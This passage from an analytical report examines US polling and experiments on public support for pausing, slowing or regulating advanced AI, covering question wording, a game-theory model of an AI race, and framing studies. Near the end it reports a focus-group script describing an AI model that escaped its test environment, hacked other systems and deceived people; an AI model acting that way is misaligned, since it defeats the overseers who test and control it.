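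People who chose the frontier mixed doubts about whether limits would work with worries about losing the lead. One man wrote, "Other countries will have no limits", and added that those countries would overtake the United States. A man on the other side also saw China as a threat, but thought the United States could handle China better than "the threat of AI amok".

| Poll | What the cautious option said about rivals | Caution | Speed |
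|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, published May 2024 | Other countries such as China may take the lead | 35% | 43% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | The United States stops any country from building powerful AI | 50% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Nothing | About 80% | About 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | China may take the lead | Majority | Minority |

The two polls from 2024 are the most useful to compare because they were only weeks apart. TIME reports that the AI Policy Institute asked whether the country should use its advantage to prevent anyone from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing, or build it as fast as possible to outpace China. Respondents preferred the cautious option by 27 points, while those in the Public First poll preferred speed by eight points.

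Part of that 35-point swing probably comes from whether the question said rivals would have to stop too. Many people seem to want restraint if it applies to everyone, but not if the United States holds back while China continues. The questions also differed in other ways. The institute favours caution, and its question assumed that the United States could make other countries obey, which a sceptic would doubt.

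The Fox News question, which Balara reports, mentioned a rival only in the option for fast development. Voters could choose careful development and still assume that the country would stay ahead. The large majority for careful development therefore shows little about how people would respond to losing the lead, and nothing about whether they thought a halt could be enforced.

Change Research stated the loss more directly in a survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. Swartz gives no exact percentages, so the article can't be used to calculate how much mentioning China reduced support. In a Change Research survey from March 2025, most voters wanted both stricter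 rules at home and a continued American lead.

A more recent poll found the public less willing to fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September survey for Politico in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. The phrase "slow down" may have put off people who would accept "stricter rules". Trump had also just rejected calls for a slowdown, and his voters were especially keen to keep a lead.

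This is some of the best evidence that support for a slowdown is soft, though it concerns losing a national lead, not a cure or a pay rise. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with China as highly important for the government, compared with about 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control. People therefore seem to care less about a lead over China than about safety when they rate each goal separately, but enough to be divided when they have to choose.

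People also disagree about whether the United States has a lead to lose. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, although many weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead might see little lead to give up, which would lower C. But they might also think an American halt would be pointless because the most advanced systems would come from China anyway, which would lower p too.

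### Whether rivals might stop as well

Many campaigners for a pause want the United States to stop together with other countries. Astral Codex Ten's post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, written partly as an imaginary debate, quotes PauseAI's demand for a treaty that China would also have to sign. The supporter in the debate separates the worry that China might refuse to sign from the worry that it might sign and then cheat. Pollsters don't seem to have asked Americans whether they would support a pause only if China joined, which is close to what the campaign wants.

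Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that a moratorium could be in each country's own interest. Opponents often assume that every country would prefer to keep building, whatever the others did. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W measures how much winning matters. If the winner loses control, both states lose K.

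Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. When the two are equally advanced and the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too if

K ≥ W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1

σ (sigma) stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, K must be at least 1.6, meaning that losing control must be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival is racing, pausing is better only when K is at least 8.9.

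Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. If the two states trust each other, they can both pause, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. Without that trust they will both race, although both would be better off pausing. Below 1.6 they race and above 8.9 they pause, whether or not they trust each other. More uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain, because a state that sprints is less sure of winning. With σ at 0.2, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

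A joint pause is harder to achieve when one state is ahead. Suppose the leading state would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice. With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and K at 2, the leading state would pause and the trailing state would race, because cutting corners would be its best chance of catching up. The man in the Public First survey feared this situation. The trailing state would have reason to join the pause only if K were at least about 3.7.

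Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly expert statements, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes from 2023 and 2024. Trump's resistance to a slowdown is a reason to be cautious about this evidence. They admit that treating a country as a single rational actor ignores electoral pressure. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

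Their argument also does not solve the problem of secret violations. If each state wants to pause only as long as the other does, each needs a way to check that the other has paused. But the argument does weaken the claim that rivals would always carry on. Americans who heard that Chinese leaders had their own reasons to fear superintelligence might raise their estimate of p, but no published poll seems to have tested this.

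Polling on a weapons treaty gives some idea of how people respond when they hear that rivals might not stop. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a proposed ban on weapons that choose when to fire without human control. At least 60% of respondents were convinced by the argument that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand. In the end, 74% wanted a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, so at least 34% found the argument convincing but supported the ban anyway.

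Support had been 81% in 2024, when the researchers surveyed registered voters instead of all adults. They told every respondent about the enemy's possible advantage, so the poll can't measure how much that argument reduced support. A ban on these weapons also wouldn't delay cures or reduce household incomes, so even people with serious doubts about enforcement had little reason to oppose it.

### Whether government could do the job

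Americans agree more about the need for AI oversight than about who should provide it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, most voters wanted AI developed carefully. When asked who should regulate it, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. Ortutay and Sanders also found that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI.

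Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found a similar pattern in a RAND survey of 2,000 adults from March and April 2025. About 78% rated monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or higher on a ten-point importance scale. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above".

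Sargent and colleagues count that answer as no opinion. Some respondents may have meant it literally and trusted none of the bodies listed, and so might also doubt that anyone could enforce a halt. Of those who chose one, more than half picked a partnership between countries or between government and business. People who thought monitoring was more important were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership. So although 72% rated American leadership in AI at six or higher, many seemed willing to involve other countries in running it.

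Many people who doubt government still seem to want it to act. In the 2025 Program for Public Consultation survey, at least 59% found the argument that the private sector could deal with risks faster than government convincing. Yet 79% supported government tests for AI that makes important decisions, so at least 38% held both views. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most voters supported measures to make the use of AI safe, and preferred them to an outright ban or no regulation.

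None of these questions asked whether officials could stop companies from building powerful AI. Checking that a company has stopped training large models might take less expertise than judging whether a new model is safe, so someone with a low opinion of regulators could prefer a simple halt over complicated safety rules. Someone else could reject both because they expect companies to influence whoever writes the rules.

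### Supporting a pause while expecting AI anyway

Many people who support a pause also expect companies to build the technology. In the Bryson Gillette survey for the Future of Life Institute, 67% thought superhuman AI would be developed and 23% thought something would prevent it. For expert-level AI, the figures were 75% and 15%. In the same survey, 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, so at least 31% must have both supported the pause and expected superhuman AI.

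That is consistent, since a pause until AI is safe could end with developers building it safely. But the Future of Life Institute reports that about half of respondents expected developers to build advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". So at least about 14% must have wanted a pause while expecting nearly the opposite.

The survey asked what people thought would happen, not whether a pause would hold if the government adopted one, so these answers don't directly measure p. Someone might expect superhuman AI only because they think Congress will never pass a law against it. The 23% who thought something would prevent it include people who expected technical obstacles, so fewer than 23% expected the government to stop it.

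In the survey, 77% of the people who knew most about what AI can do expected developers to build superhuman AI, compared with 54% of those who knew least. The more knowledgeable group was also more cautious, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pessimism about stopping AI weakened support for restraint. Perhaps they saw more danger, which made B high enough to outweigh a low p.

Others may have supported a pause in the poll to express disapproval of AI companies, without weighing the consequences, much as a person might sign a petition without expecting it to succeed. For them, p wouldn't matter, and a reminder that China would ignore the pause would not change their answer.

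Comments on a reader poll in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* show that people can strongly disapprove of AI development and still believe that nothing will stop it. Of 1,787 readers, 46% wanted to stop AI development now and 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards existed. The belief that it was already too late appeared in the comments, not in the poll results that Live Science reports. One reader wrote, "It is too late", and was thankful to be too old to see the "catastrophe".

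The percentages aren't a reliable measure of public opinion because readers chose to take part. In *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI*, Afifi-Sabet invited them to vote on whether to stop AI before it could "snuff us out". This wording probably attracted worried readers and encouraged them to choose a halt. The comments are useful only as examples of how people reason.

People who answer polls to express disapproval would probably ignore both a stated drawback and any doubt about enforcement. Their support would look durable in every poll, without their having decided that a delayed cure was acceptable. They might still change their minds if a real law threatened to delay a treatment they needed.

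## Slowing, binding standards or a ban: what happens when a middle option is offered

People who back a pause to express disapproval of AI companies may do so because the question offers no other way to restrain them. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between different kinds of restraint, which is the closest thing to a direct test of the conditional view. If that view is right, most supporters of a halt should switch to binding safety rules when those are offered.

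### Three approaches, two at a time

The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10–11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Three questions each paired two of the same three approaches. AIPI published the exact wording in its toplines, the full list of questions and answers. Under "No regulation", companies would face no new rules, and users would be responsible for anything illegal done with AI. Under "Regulatory guardrails", the law would require safety and security measures for the most advanced models, including "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". Under "Ban", it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", until research proved such systems safe.

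The third proposal is really a pause with a strict condition for ending it, although voters saw it labelled as a ban.

| Pair offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Standards or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was binding standards than when it was no regulation. The institute seems to have asked everyone all three questions, because its toplines give a separate number of respondents for questions that only some voters answered and give none for these. If so, at least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, compared with 26% and 18% when the alternative was standards.

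The three results also give a rough estimate of how voters would rank the options. If everyone answered consistently and saw standards as lying between the other two options, the following breakdown reproduces every figure in the first table to within a point.

| Order of preference | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Standards, then ban, then no regulation | 42% |
| Standards, then no regulation, then ban | 9% |
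| Standards first, unsure about the other two | 7% |
| Ban, then standards, then no regulation | 21% |
| No regulation, then standards, then ban | 8% |
| Unsure throughout | 13% |

On this estimate, the largest group of voters wants a halt only if the alternative is to leave AI companies alone. They prefer standards to a halt, as the conditional view predicts. The durable view wrongly predicted that most supporters of a halt would still choose it when standards were also an option.

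The soft view is harder to rule out, because people without a firm opinion often choose the middle of three options. Each question offered voters only two options, so they couldn't just pick the middle one. But if they answered in the published order, they had seen all three options by the last question and could have thought of standards as the moderate choice. They had also chosen standards two questions earlier.

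### The data centre pair

The institute asked the same kind of question about new data centres in the voter's community. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose not to allow new ones, 21% chose to allow them and 22% were not sure. When the alternative was a data centre with guardrails, 38% chose not to allow new ones, 47% chose the regulated data centre and 15% were not sure. The wording of the ban was identical in both questions.

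The 19-point fall means that about a third of the ban's supporters left it, if the same people answered both questions, as they seem to have done. The fall is a net figure, so more than 19% of voters must have left the ban if anyone moved to it. Few people had reason to move to it, since they would have to prefer an unregulated data centre to none, but none to a regulated one. The simplest explanation is that the regulated data centre attracted the 19% of voters who left the ban, the 21% who had accepted an unregulated one and 7% who had been unsure, which adds up exactly to its 47% support.

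Chance can't explain a change this large. Even if the institute had put each question to a different half of the sample, the margin of error for the difference would have been about 8.4 points. But the same people answered both questions, so their earlier answers could have affected their later ones, which separate groups would have avoided. In the published order, a question between these two offered a regulated or an unregulated data centre, and voters preferred the regulated one by 73% to 6%. Some might have chosen it again to be consistent. Others might have noticed that only the alternative had changed and felt that the pollster expected a different answer.

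The fall was also much smaller than the 42-point fall for the ban on powerful AI. One likely reason is that the data centre guardrails applied to the AI systems rather than the building. They covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, but would do nothing about electricity bills or water use. Someone who objected to living near the data centre had no reason to change their answer. The guardrails for powerful AI, by contrast, dealt with the dangers that might lead someone to want a ban. People seem to stop supporting a ban when the alternative addresses their reason for wanting one. A local ban may also seem to sacrifice little, because the company can build somewhere else.

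Republican support for the local ban fell from 49% to 29%, and 54% of Republicans chose the regulated data centre. Democratic support for the ban fell from 63% to 44%, which left Democrats evenly split.

The people who switched from a ban to a data centre with rules still wanted AI regulated. The last question didn't offer the option of no rules, but the question before it did, and only 6% chose it. Some of these voters may no longer have wanted a slowdown, though. A company could build a data centre with guardrails as quickly as one without them, and retraining workers doesn't delay a new model, so the survey doesn't show that people who chose the milder option still wanted AI slowed.

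### Which drawbacks voters saw

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's own account of the results, describes the central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". The toplines don't support that description, because neither the three questions on powerful AI nor the data centre questions included an argument against either option. They didn't mention that standards might delay a product, raise its price or hold up a treatment, or that a ban might do so for longer.

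Other questions in the survey did state drawbacks, each alongside an argument in favour:

| Policy | Drawbacks stated | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Cybersecurity requirements | Costly compliance, slower development | 70% | 14% |
| Formal safety review | Red tape, slower innovation, control by officials | 65% | 19% |
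| Government tests for national security risks | Government influence, slower American development | 59% | 23% |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | Foreign influence, slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% |

These results partly answer the objection that voters weren't told about any drawbacks of standards. Policies much like the guardrails kept majority support when voters read that the policies could slow AI down. International standards had the lowest support, and only in that question, out of the five, did voters read a warning that China might carry on without restrictions. But the questions covered different policies as well as different drawbacks, so the gap between 71% and 55% doesn't measure the effect of mentioning China.

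"Slower innovation" is also as vague a drawback as the delayed "breakthroughs" in the Axios Harris poll. The survey therefore doesn't answer the last of the five questions set out earlier, whether total support for restraint would hold if people had a middle option and knew that it would mean giving up something they cared about. To answer it, a pollster could offer respondents three options (no regulation, standards or a pause) and tell a random half of the sample how long each would delay a particular treatment.

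### An attractive standard and a bare ban

The descriptions of the two options also favoured standards. Voters read that the standards would prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons and from escaping human control, as though a law could guarantee both. Anyone who believed the description had little reason to choose a ban, since standards would remove the danger and still allow more powerful AI. The 21% who chose the ban anyway must have doubted that the standards would work, or disliked powerful AI for some other reason.

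The ban had a less appealing description, which included a condition for lifting it but did not mention the dangers it would avert. In the data centre question, the ban was described in one sentence, while the alternative was a long list of protections, including help for workers, which might attract people who had no strong views on AI safety.

The institute described the ban in virtually the same bare terms in both questions about powerful AI, so that wording can't explain why support fell from 63% to 21%. The change must come from the alternative, either because voters liked the policy or because they liked how the institute described it, and the survey results don't show which. The description of "No regulation" was also unattractive, because it put the blame on users and no new rules on the companies that made the models. A milder version might have reduced the 63%, just as a more modest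 description of standards might have raised the 21%. The 42-point difference is therefore probably too large, but it would take very different descriptions to remove it.

A more basic difficulty is that a strict standard can amount to a pause. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and 8% disagreed. Taken literally, that would halt work on superintelligence until companies met the condition. At least 48% of voters both agreed with it and preferred standards to the ban. Some of the 82% probably reflects a tendency to agree with survey statements, and the ban covered anything more powerful than existing systems, so a voter could consistently want the next model but not a superhuman one. But if Clare's critic was right that nobody can yet prove such systems safe, the standards could stop development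 too, and some of the people who chose them may have wanted that.

### Whether the sponsor matters

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution on AI and wants laws such as binding standards, so it suits the institute that standards got more support than either a ban or no regulation. The institute points out that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording, and the results were similar. This suggests that its online sample is reliable, but a slanted question would have skewed both polls in the same way.

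The December 2025 Fox News poll that Balara reports is better evidence that few voters want AI left unregulated, because its pollsters don't campaign on AI. Only about 1 in 10 voters wanted no regulation, close to the institute's 8%, so this finding doesn't seem to depend on who asks. But nobody else appears to have retested the most important result here, voters' choice between standards and a temporary ban.

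A CBS News poll published on 18 September 2026 comes closest. It reported that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about AI's scientific advances, but pessimism about the technology outweighed optimism overall. Fear of serious harm evidently doesn't lead most people to want a complete stop, perhaps because they also hope for some of the discoveries. The poll came out six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, when a proposal to slow down without halting was getting heavy news coverage, so more people than usual may have had that option in mind.

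The CBS News result also supports the conditional view, though its middle option was slowing AI down rather than binding standards. It can be consistent with polls in which most people support a pause, because "stop" sounds permanent and someone could reasonably see a temporary pause as one way of slowing AI down.

### An early sign in 2024

A similar pattern had appeared two years before the institute's survey, in the Public First survey published in May 2024. Dupont and colleagues asked people whether each of a long list of AI policies should happen now, wasn't necessary yet but might be later, or was a bad idea. Only 22% wanted to ban new AI research now, and 35% called a ban a bad idea. The only other policies with more opponents than immediate supporters were a tax on the use of AI models (32% against, 24% in favour) and more government funding for AI research (34% against, 22% in favour).

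A year earlier, 51% had supported a pause in the Rethink Priorities survey. Differences between the proposals could explain the gap without any change in opinion. Public First's ban covered "new research into AI", which includes everything from chatbots to tumour detection, and it had no end date. People could also choose many other ways to restrain AI from the list. For example, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for harm from their technology, and 60% wanted them to disclose details of their models and safety testing.

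Around half of respondents were open to a research ban at some point, and at least half of those people were putting off a decision or waiting for AI to become more dangerous. They could express this by answering "not yet, but perhaps later". A question that only let them support or oppose the ban would have made them pick a side, and the same people might have looked like firm supporters in one poll and firm opponents in another.

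Party differences have also changed, which suggests that neither party's supporters have settled views on a ban. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support a ban in 2024, but much less likely in the institute's 2026 survey. Trump's support for fast AI development may explain part of the change, although the two proposed bans were different.

### What "63% back a ban" means

The 63% figure is accurate, but it is the share who preferred a temporary ban to no regulation. The AI Policy Institute interprets it in much the same way, as a rejection of unregulated AI "more than a call for prohibition". When the alternative was standards, 21% preferred a ban, so a headline that gave the 63% without mentioning the alternative would make committed support look three times as high.

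Quoting only the 21% would also be misleading, because it leaves out the voters, about 42% on the estimate above, who would choose standards first but accept a halt if they couldn't have them. The share that matters for policy depends on what Congress would otherwise do. These voters may stop supporting a ban if Congress passes binding standards, but they may return to supporting a halt if it passes nothing or passes rules that voters see as empty.

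Ordinary pause questions don't specify the alternative to a pause, so respondents have to imagine one. Support was 67% in the Verasight poll and 64% in the Future of Life Institute poll, close to the 63% who chose a temporary ban over no regulation. Perhaps many respondents assume that the alternative is letting companies do as they like. If so, those majorities probably include many people who would prefer binding standards to a pause.

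The preference for regulation over a pause or ban looks larger when people have to choose between them. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, where people could support several policies at once, slow, heavily regulated development was only about nine points more popular than an immediate pause. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose, standards led the ban by 45 points. Someone who supports both policies in the first kind of poll may still clearly prefer one, but only the second kind would show it.

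## Experiments that add or remove arguments and benefits

Since 2019, researchers have also tested views on AI by randomly giving people different information or proposals. None of these experiments tests whether naming a specific loss changes support for a pause, but some are similar enough to suggest which arguments change people's answers and by how much.

### How to read a conjoint estimate

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran the largest conjoint experiment on AI rules, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, about 2,000 in each country. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".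 The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Since one proposal in each pair wins, the average win rate is 50%, so a 12-point gap means safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so people weren't choosing between aims. In the other pairs, the safety proposal must have won roughly 60% of the time.

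That 60% could mean that a fifth of people always choose safety and the rest ignore the aim and pick at random, or that everyone leans slightly towards safety, so it isn't the share of people who prefer safety. It also doesn't show how many people would vote for a safety law. Conjoint estimates are good for comparing features. For example, the aim of a proposal mattered about four times as much as who wrote the rules or whether they were international.

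The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in India, and in China it was small enough to be due to chance. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable cared more about safety, while people with high incomes, higher education and professional jobs cared somewhat less. On average, people rated even the innovation proposals above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so many who chose safety also liked innovation.

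Before comparing proposals, all participants read a short text on AI's benefits and risks, which mentioned productivity and economic growth in the workplace. They still preferred safety after reading it, which is consistent with durable support. But the study had no comparison group that hadn't read about the benefits, and a rule "to strengthen safety" doesn't necessarily slow AI down.

Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, tested economic effects more directly. In 2019 he asked 932 people in five countries which algorithm in each of five pairs "should be prohibited". The algorithms differed in seven ways, including their effect on jobs and their use of personal data. Ehret reports average marginal component effects. Each is the change in the chance that people prohibit an algorithm when one feature changes, averaged over combinations of the other features. The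 table gives some of these effects in percentage points.

| Country | High risk of unemployment for people like the respondent | New jobs created | Data collected without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9 |
| India | +7 | −7 | +8 |

The Indian figure for unemployment refers to a "somewhat high" risk, and the Chilean figure for data is so close to zero that it could be due to chance.

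Respondents were less likely to prohibit an algorithm if it created jobs. This effect was about as large as the opposite effect of threatening the respondent's own job, even though the new jobs would go to society in general. People seem to count economic benefits when they decide what to restrict. But respondents were no less likely than average to choose to prohibit an algorithm that discriminated, took data without consent and made decisions nobody could understand, even if it created jobs and threatened none.

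If the same effects applied to a pause, naming an economic benefit might reduce support for it by 7 to 14 points, but this is a weak basis for a forecast. Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, so the experiment measured which one they would ban, not whether they wanted a ban at all. Ehret also had fewer than 200 respondents per country on average, none of them American, and surveyed them three years before ChatGPT.

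### After reading about the benefits

Framing experiments give random groups different texts about the same subject and then ask everyone the same questions. The effect of a text is the difference between its readers' answers and those of a control group that read nothing or only a definition. In the most relevant American example, from May 2024, 829 people read a mock news article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". The benefits it listed were more accurate diagnosis and personalised treatment, more efficient work, safer streets and better teaching. Another 877 read an article of similar length about the risks in the same areas, and 1,330 read only a brief definition of AI. The table shows how much each article changed the average answer on scales from 1 to 7.

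| What people rated | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's future effect on jobs, health care and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The bottom row comes closest to a slowdown, since understanding every future problem could take years. Readers of the benefits article became slightly more positive about AI but showed no clear change in how much caution they wanted before new releases. This is some of the better evidence of durable support for a slowdown. But the article never mentioned that caution would delay the benefits, so readers could want both caution and the benefits.

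The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers were probably more patient than the control group, and patient people may think differently about AI. The published account also gives the same effects on support for AI as on whether people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair of numbers could be a copying error.

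Shorter texts seem to have less effect than a 400-word article, and a poll question has room for only a sentence or two. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some respondents read one sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference. A vague sentence about lost benefits would probably not change support for a pause much either, though a sentence about a particular disease might do more.

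Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025) tested a more specific benefit in a preregistered online experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and others read that AI might use as much electricity as a whole country. A control group read neither. Everyone then rated the statement that AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, on a scale from −100 to 100.

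There is only thin evidence that the positive message lowered support for regulation, although the abstract lists this among its effects. Support averaged about 42 in the control group and was 4.2 points lower among people who read about energy savings. This difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it tests for a change in only one direction. When the text cited a news article instead of a scientist, the fall was 6 points and did pass the test. But the source affected only one of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, a preference about fridges, so there is little reason to think journalists are especially persuasive about regulation. The negative message raised support by 5.4 points, which was significant.

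The positive message raised readers' opinion of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points, five times as much as it lowered their support for regulation. The small drop in support is striking because good news about energy removes part of the reason for environmental rules. News about cures wouldn't make a dangerous AI system safer, so it could reduce support for a pause only by making people think they would lose more from it.

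### Arguments about the danger

Opponents of a slowdown can also argue that AI is less dangerous than people fear. In the earlier model, this lowers B, the benefit of a pause that works. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four small polls with about 570 participants in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, read an argument that AI is risky, and then estimated the chance again.

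In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split this uneven would happen about once in 80 polls. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same.

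The result suggests that listing objections can cancel an argument's effect or reverse it. But AI Impacts compared separate polls and didn't randomly assign the counterarguments. The answers were also noisy. As a control, some participants read that AI might contribute a lot to music production, presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, and they found it more compelling than most of the real arguments.

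Counterarguments had no such effect at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at the start and end. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Of those who had heard little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

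This audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates were already very high at the start. There was no control group, and some people may have felt that the speaker wanted a higher number. Still, the host raised objections, and estimates went up anyway. One difference from the AI Impacts poll is that Soares was there to answer the objections. A reader of the AI Impacts results had similarly suggested following each counterargument with a reply. The effect of an argument may therefore depend on which side comes last, and a poll question that ends with a drawback puts the case against the pause last.

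Focus groups can show why people reject an argument, although they are too small to show how many people do. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions as they listened. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants disbelieved many of the optimistic script's claims about rapid improvements in health, lifespan, food production and the economy. This is compatible with the Annenberg survey, in which 57% expected AI to help medical research, because people can expect some help from AI without expecting rapid improvements. A survey question about what a slowdown would sacrifice should therefore probably name a modest and specific loss.

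Participants were also sceptical of the dangers until they heard about a real incident. The first script for safety rules relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives found unconvincing. The second described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. Engagious reports that this example made catastrophic risks believable and that most participants hadn't heard of the incident before.

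Participants raised doubts about enforcement without prompting. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to mishandle them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't hold back if the United States did, so most of these men supported a stronger policy, a binding international agreement. The scripts proposed measures such as government testing, incident reports and an emergency off switch, but not a pause.

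### A 2023 question in two versions

An early poll appears to have asked about a slowdown with and without arguments, but accounts of it disagree. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute on 18–21 July 2023. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* repeats those figures and gives 72% and 15% for a version of the question "with more detail". If those figures are right, the extra detail nearly doubled the share who wanted faster AI and did not change the share who wanted a slowdown.

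Judging by the published wording, the press release probably combined the 72% from one question with the 8% from another. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) quotes two questions from the poll. In the plain one, 72% chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly. In the other, which voters answered after reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". The AI Policy Institute's home page also gives 82% and 8%. The 15% matches neither question. The press release contains at least one other error, since it gives the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as both 83% and 86%.

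If AI Impacts has the figures right, caution was ten points more popular in the version with arguments. This doesn't show that the arguments helped, because "slowly and deliberately" sounds wiser than "slow down". A March 2023 poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress had a much closer result. According to AI Impacts, 56% agreed with a message for slowing AI and 35% agreed with an opposing message.

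### How close the studies come to a slowdown

| Study | Did researchers randomly vary the information? | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Yes | Choice between proposals for AI rules |
| Ehret | Yes | Which of two algorithms to prohibit |
| Benefits and risks articles, 2024 | Yes | Support for AI, regulation and caution before release |
| *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* | Yes | Support for developing, funding and banning AI |
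| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes | Support for environmental rules on AI companies |
| AI Impacts | Yes, but not the counterarguments | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
| Kestin and Soares | No | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
| Engagious | No | Reactions to messages about safety rules |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | No | Preference for slower or faster AI |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Yes | Support for a six-month pause |

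Only YouGov's experiment randomly varied the wording of a question about a pause, with the small groups and mixed counter-argument described earlier.

A better test might find an effect, because Elsey and Moss found in 2023 that people who thought AI would do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. If their optimism caused their opposition, persuading other people of the benefits should reduce support for a pause. But a general liking for new technology could explain both their optimism and their opposition, in which case mentioning cures might not change support.

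### The missing experiment

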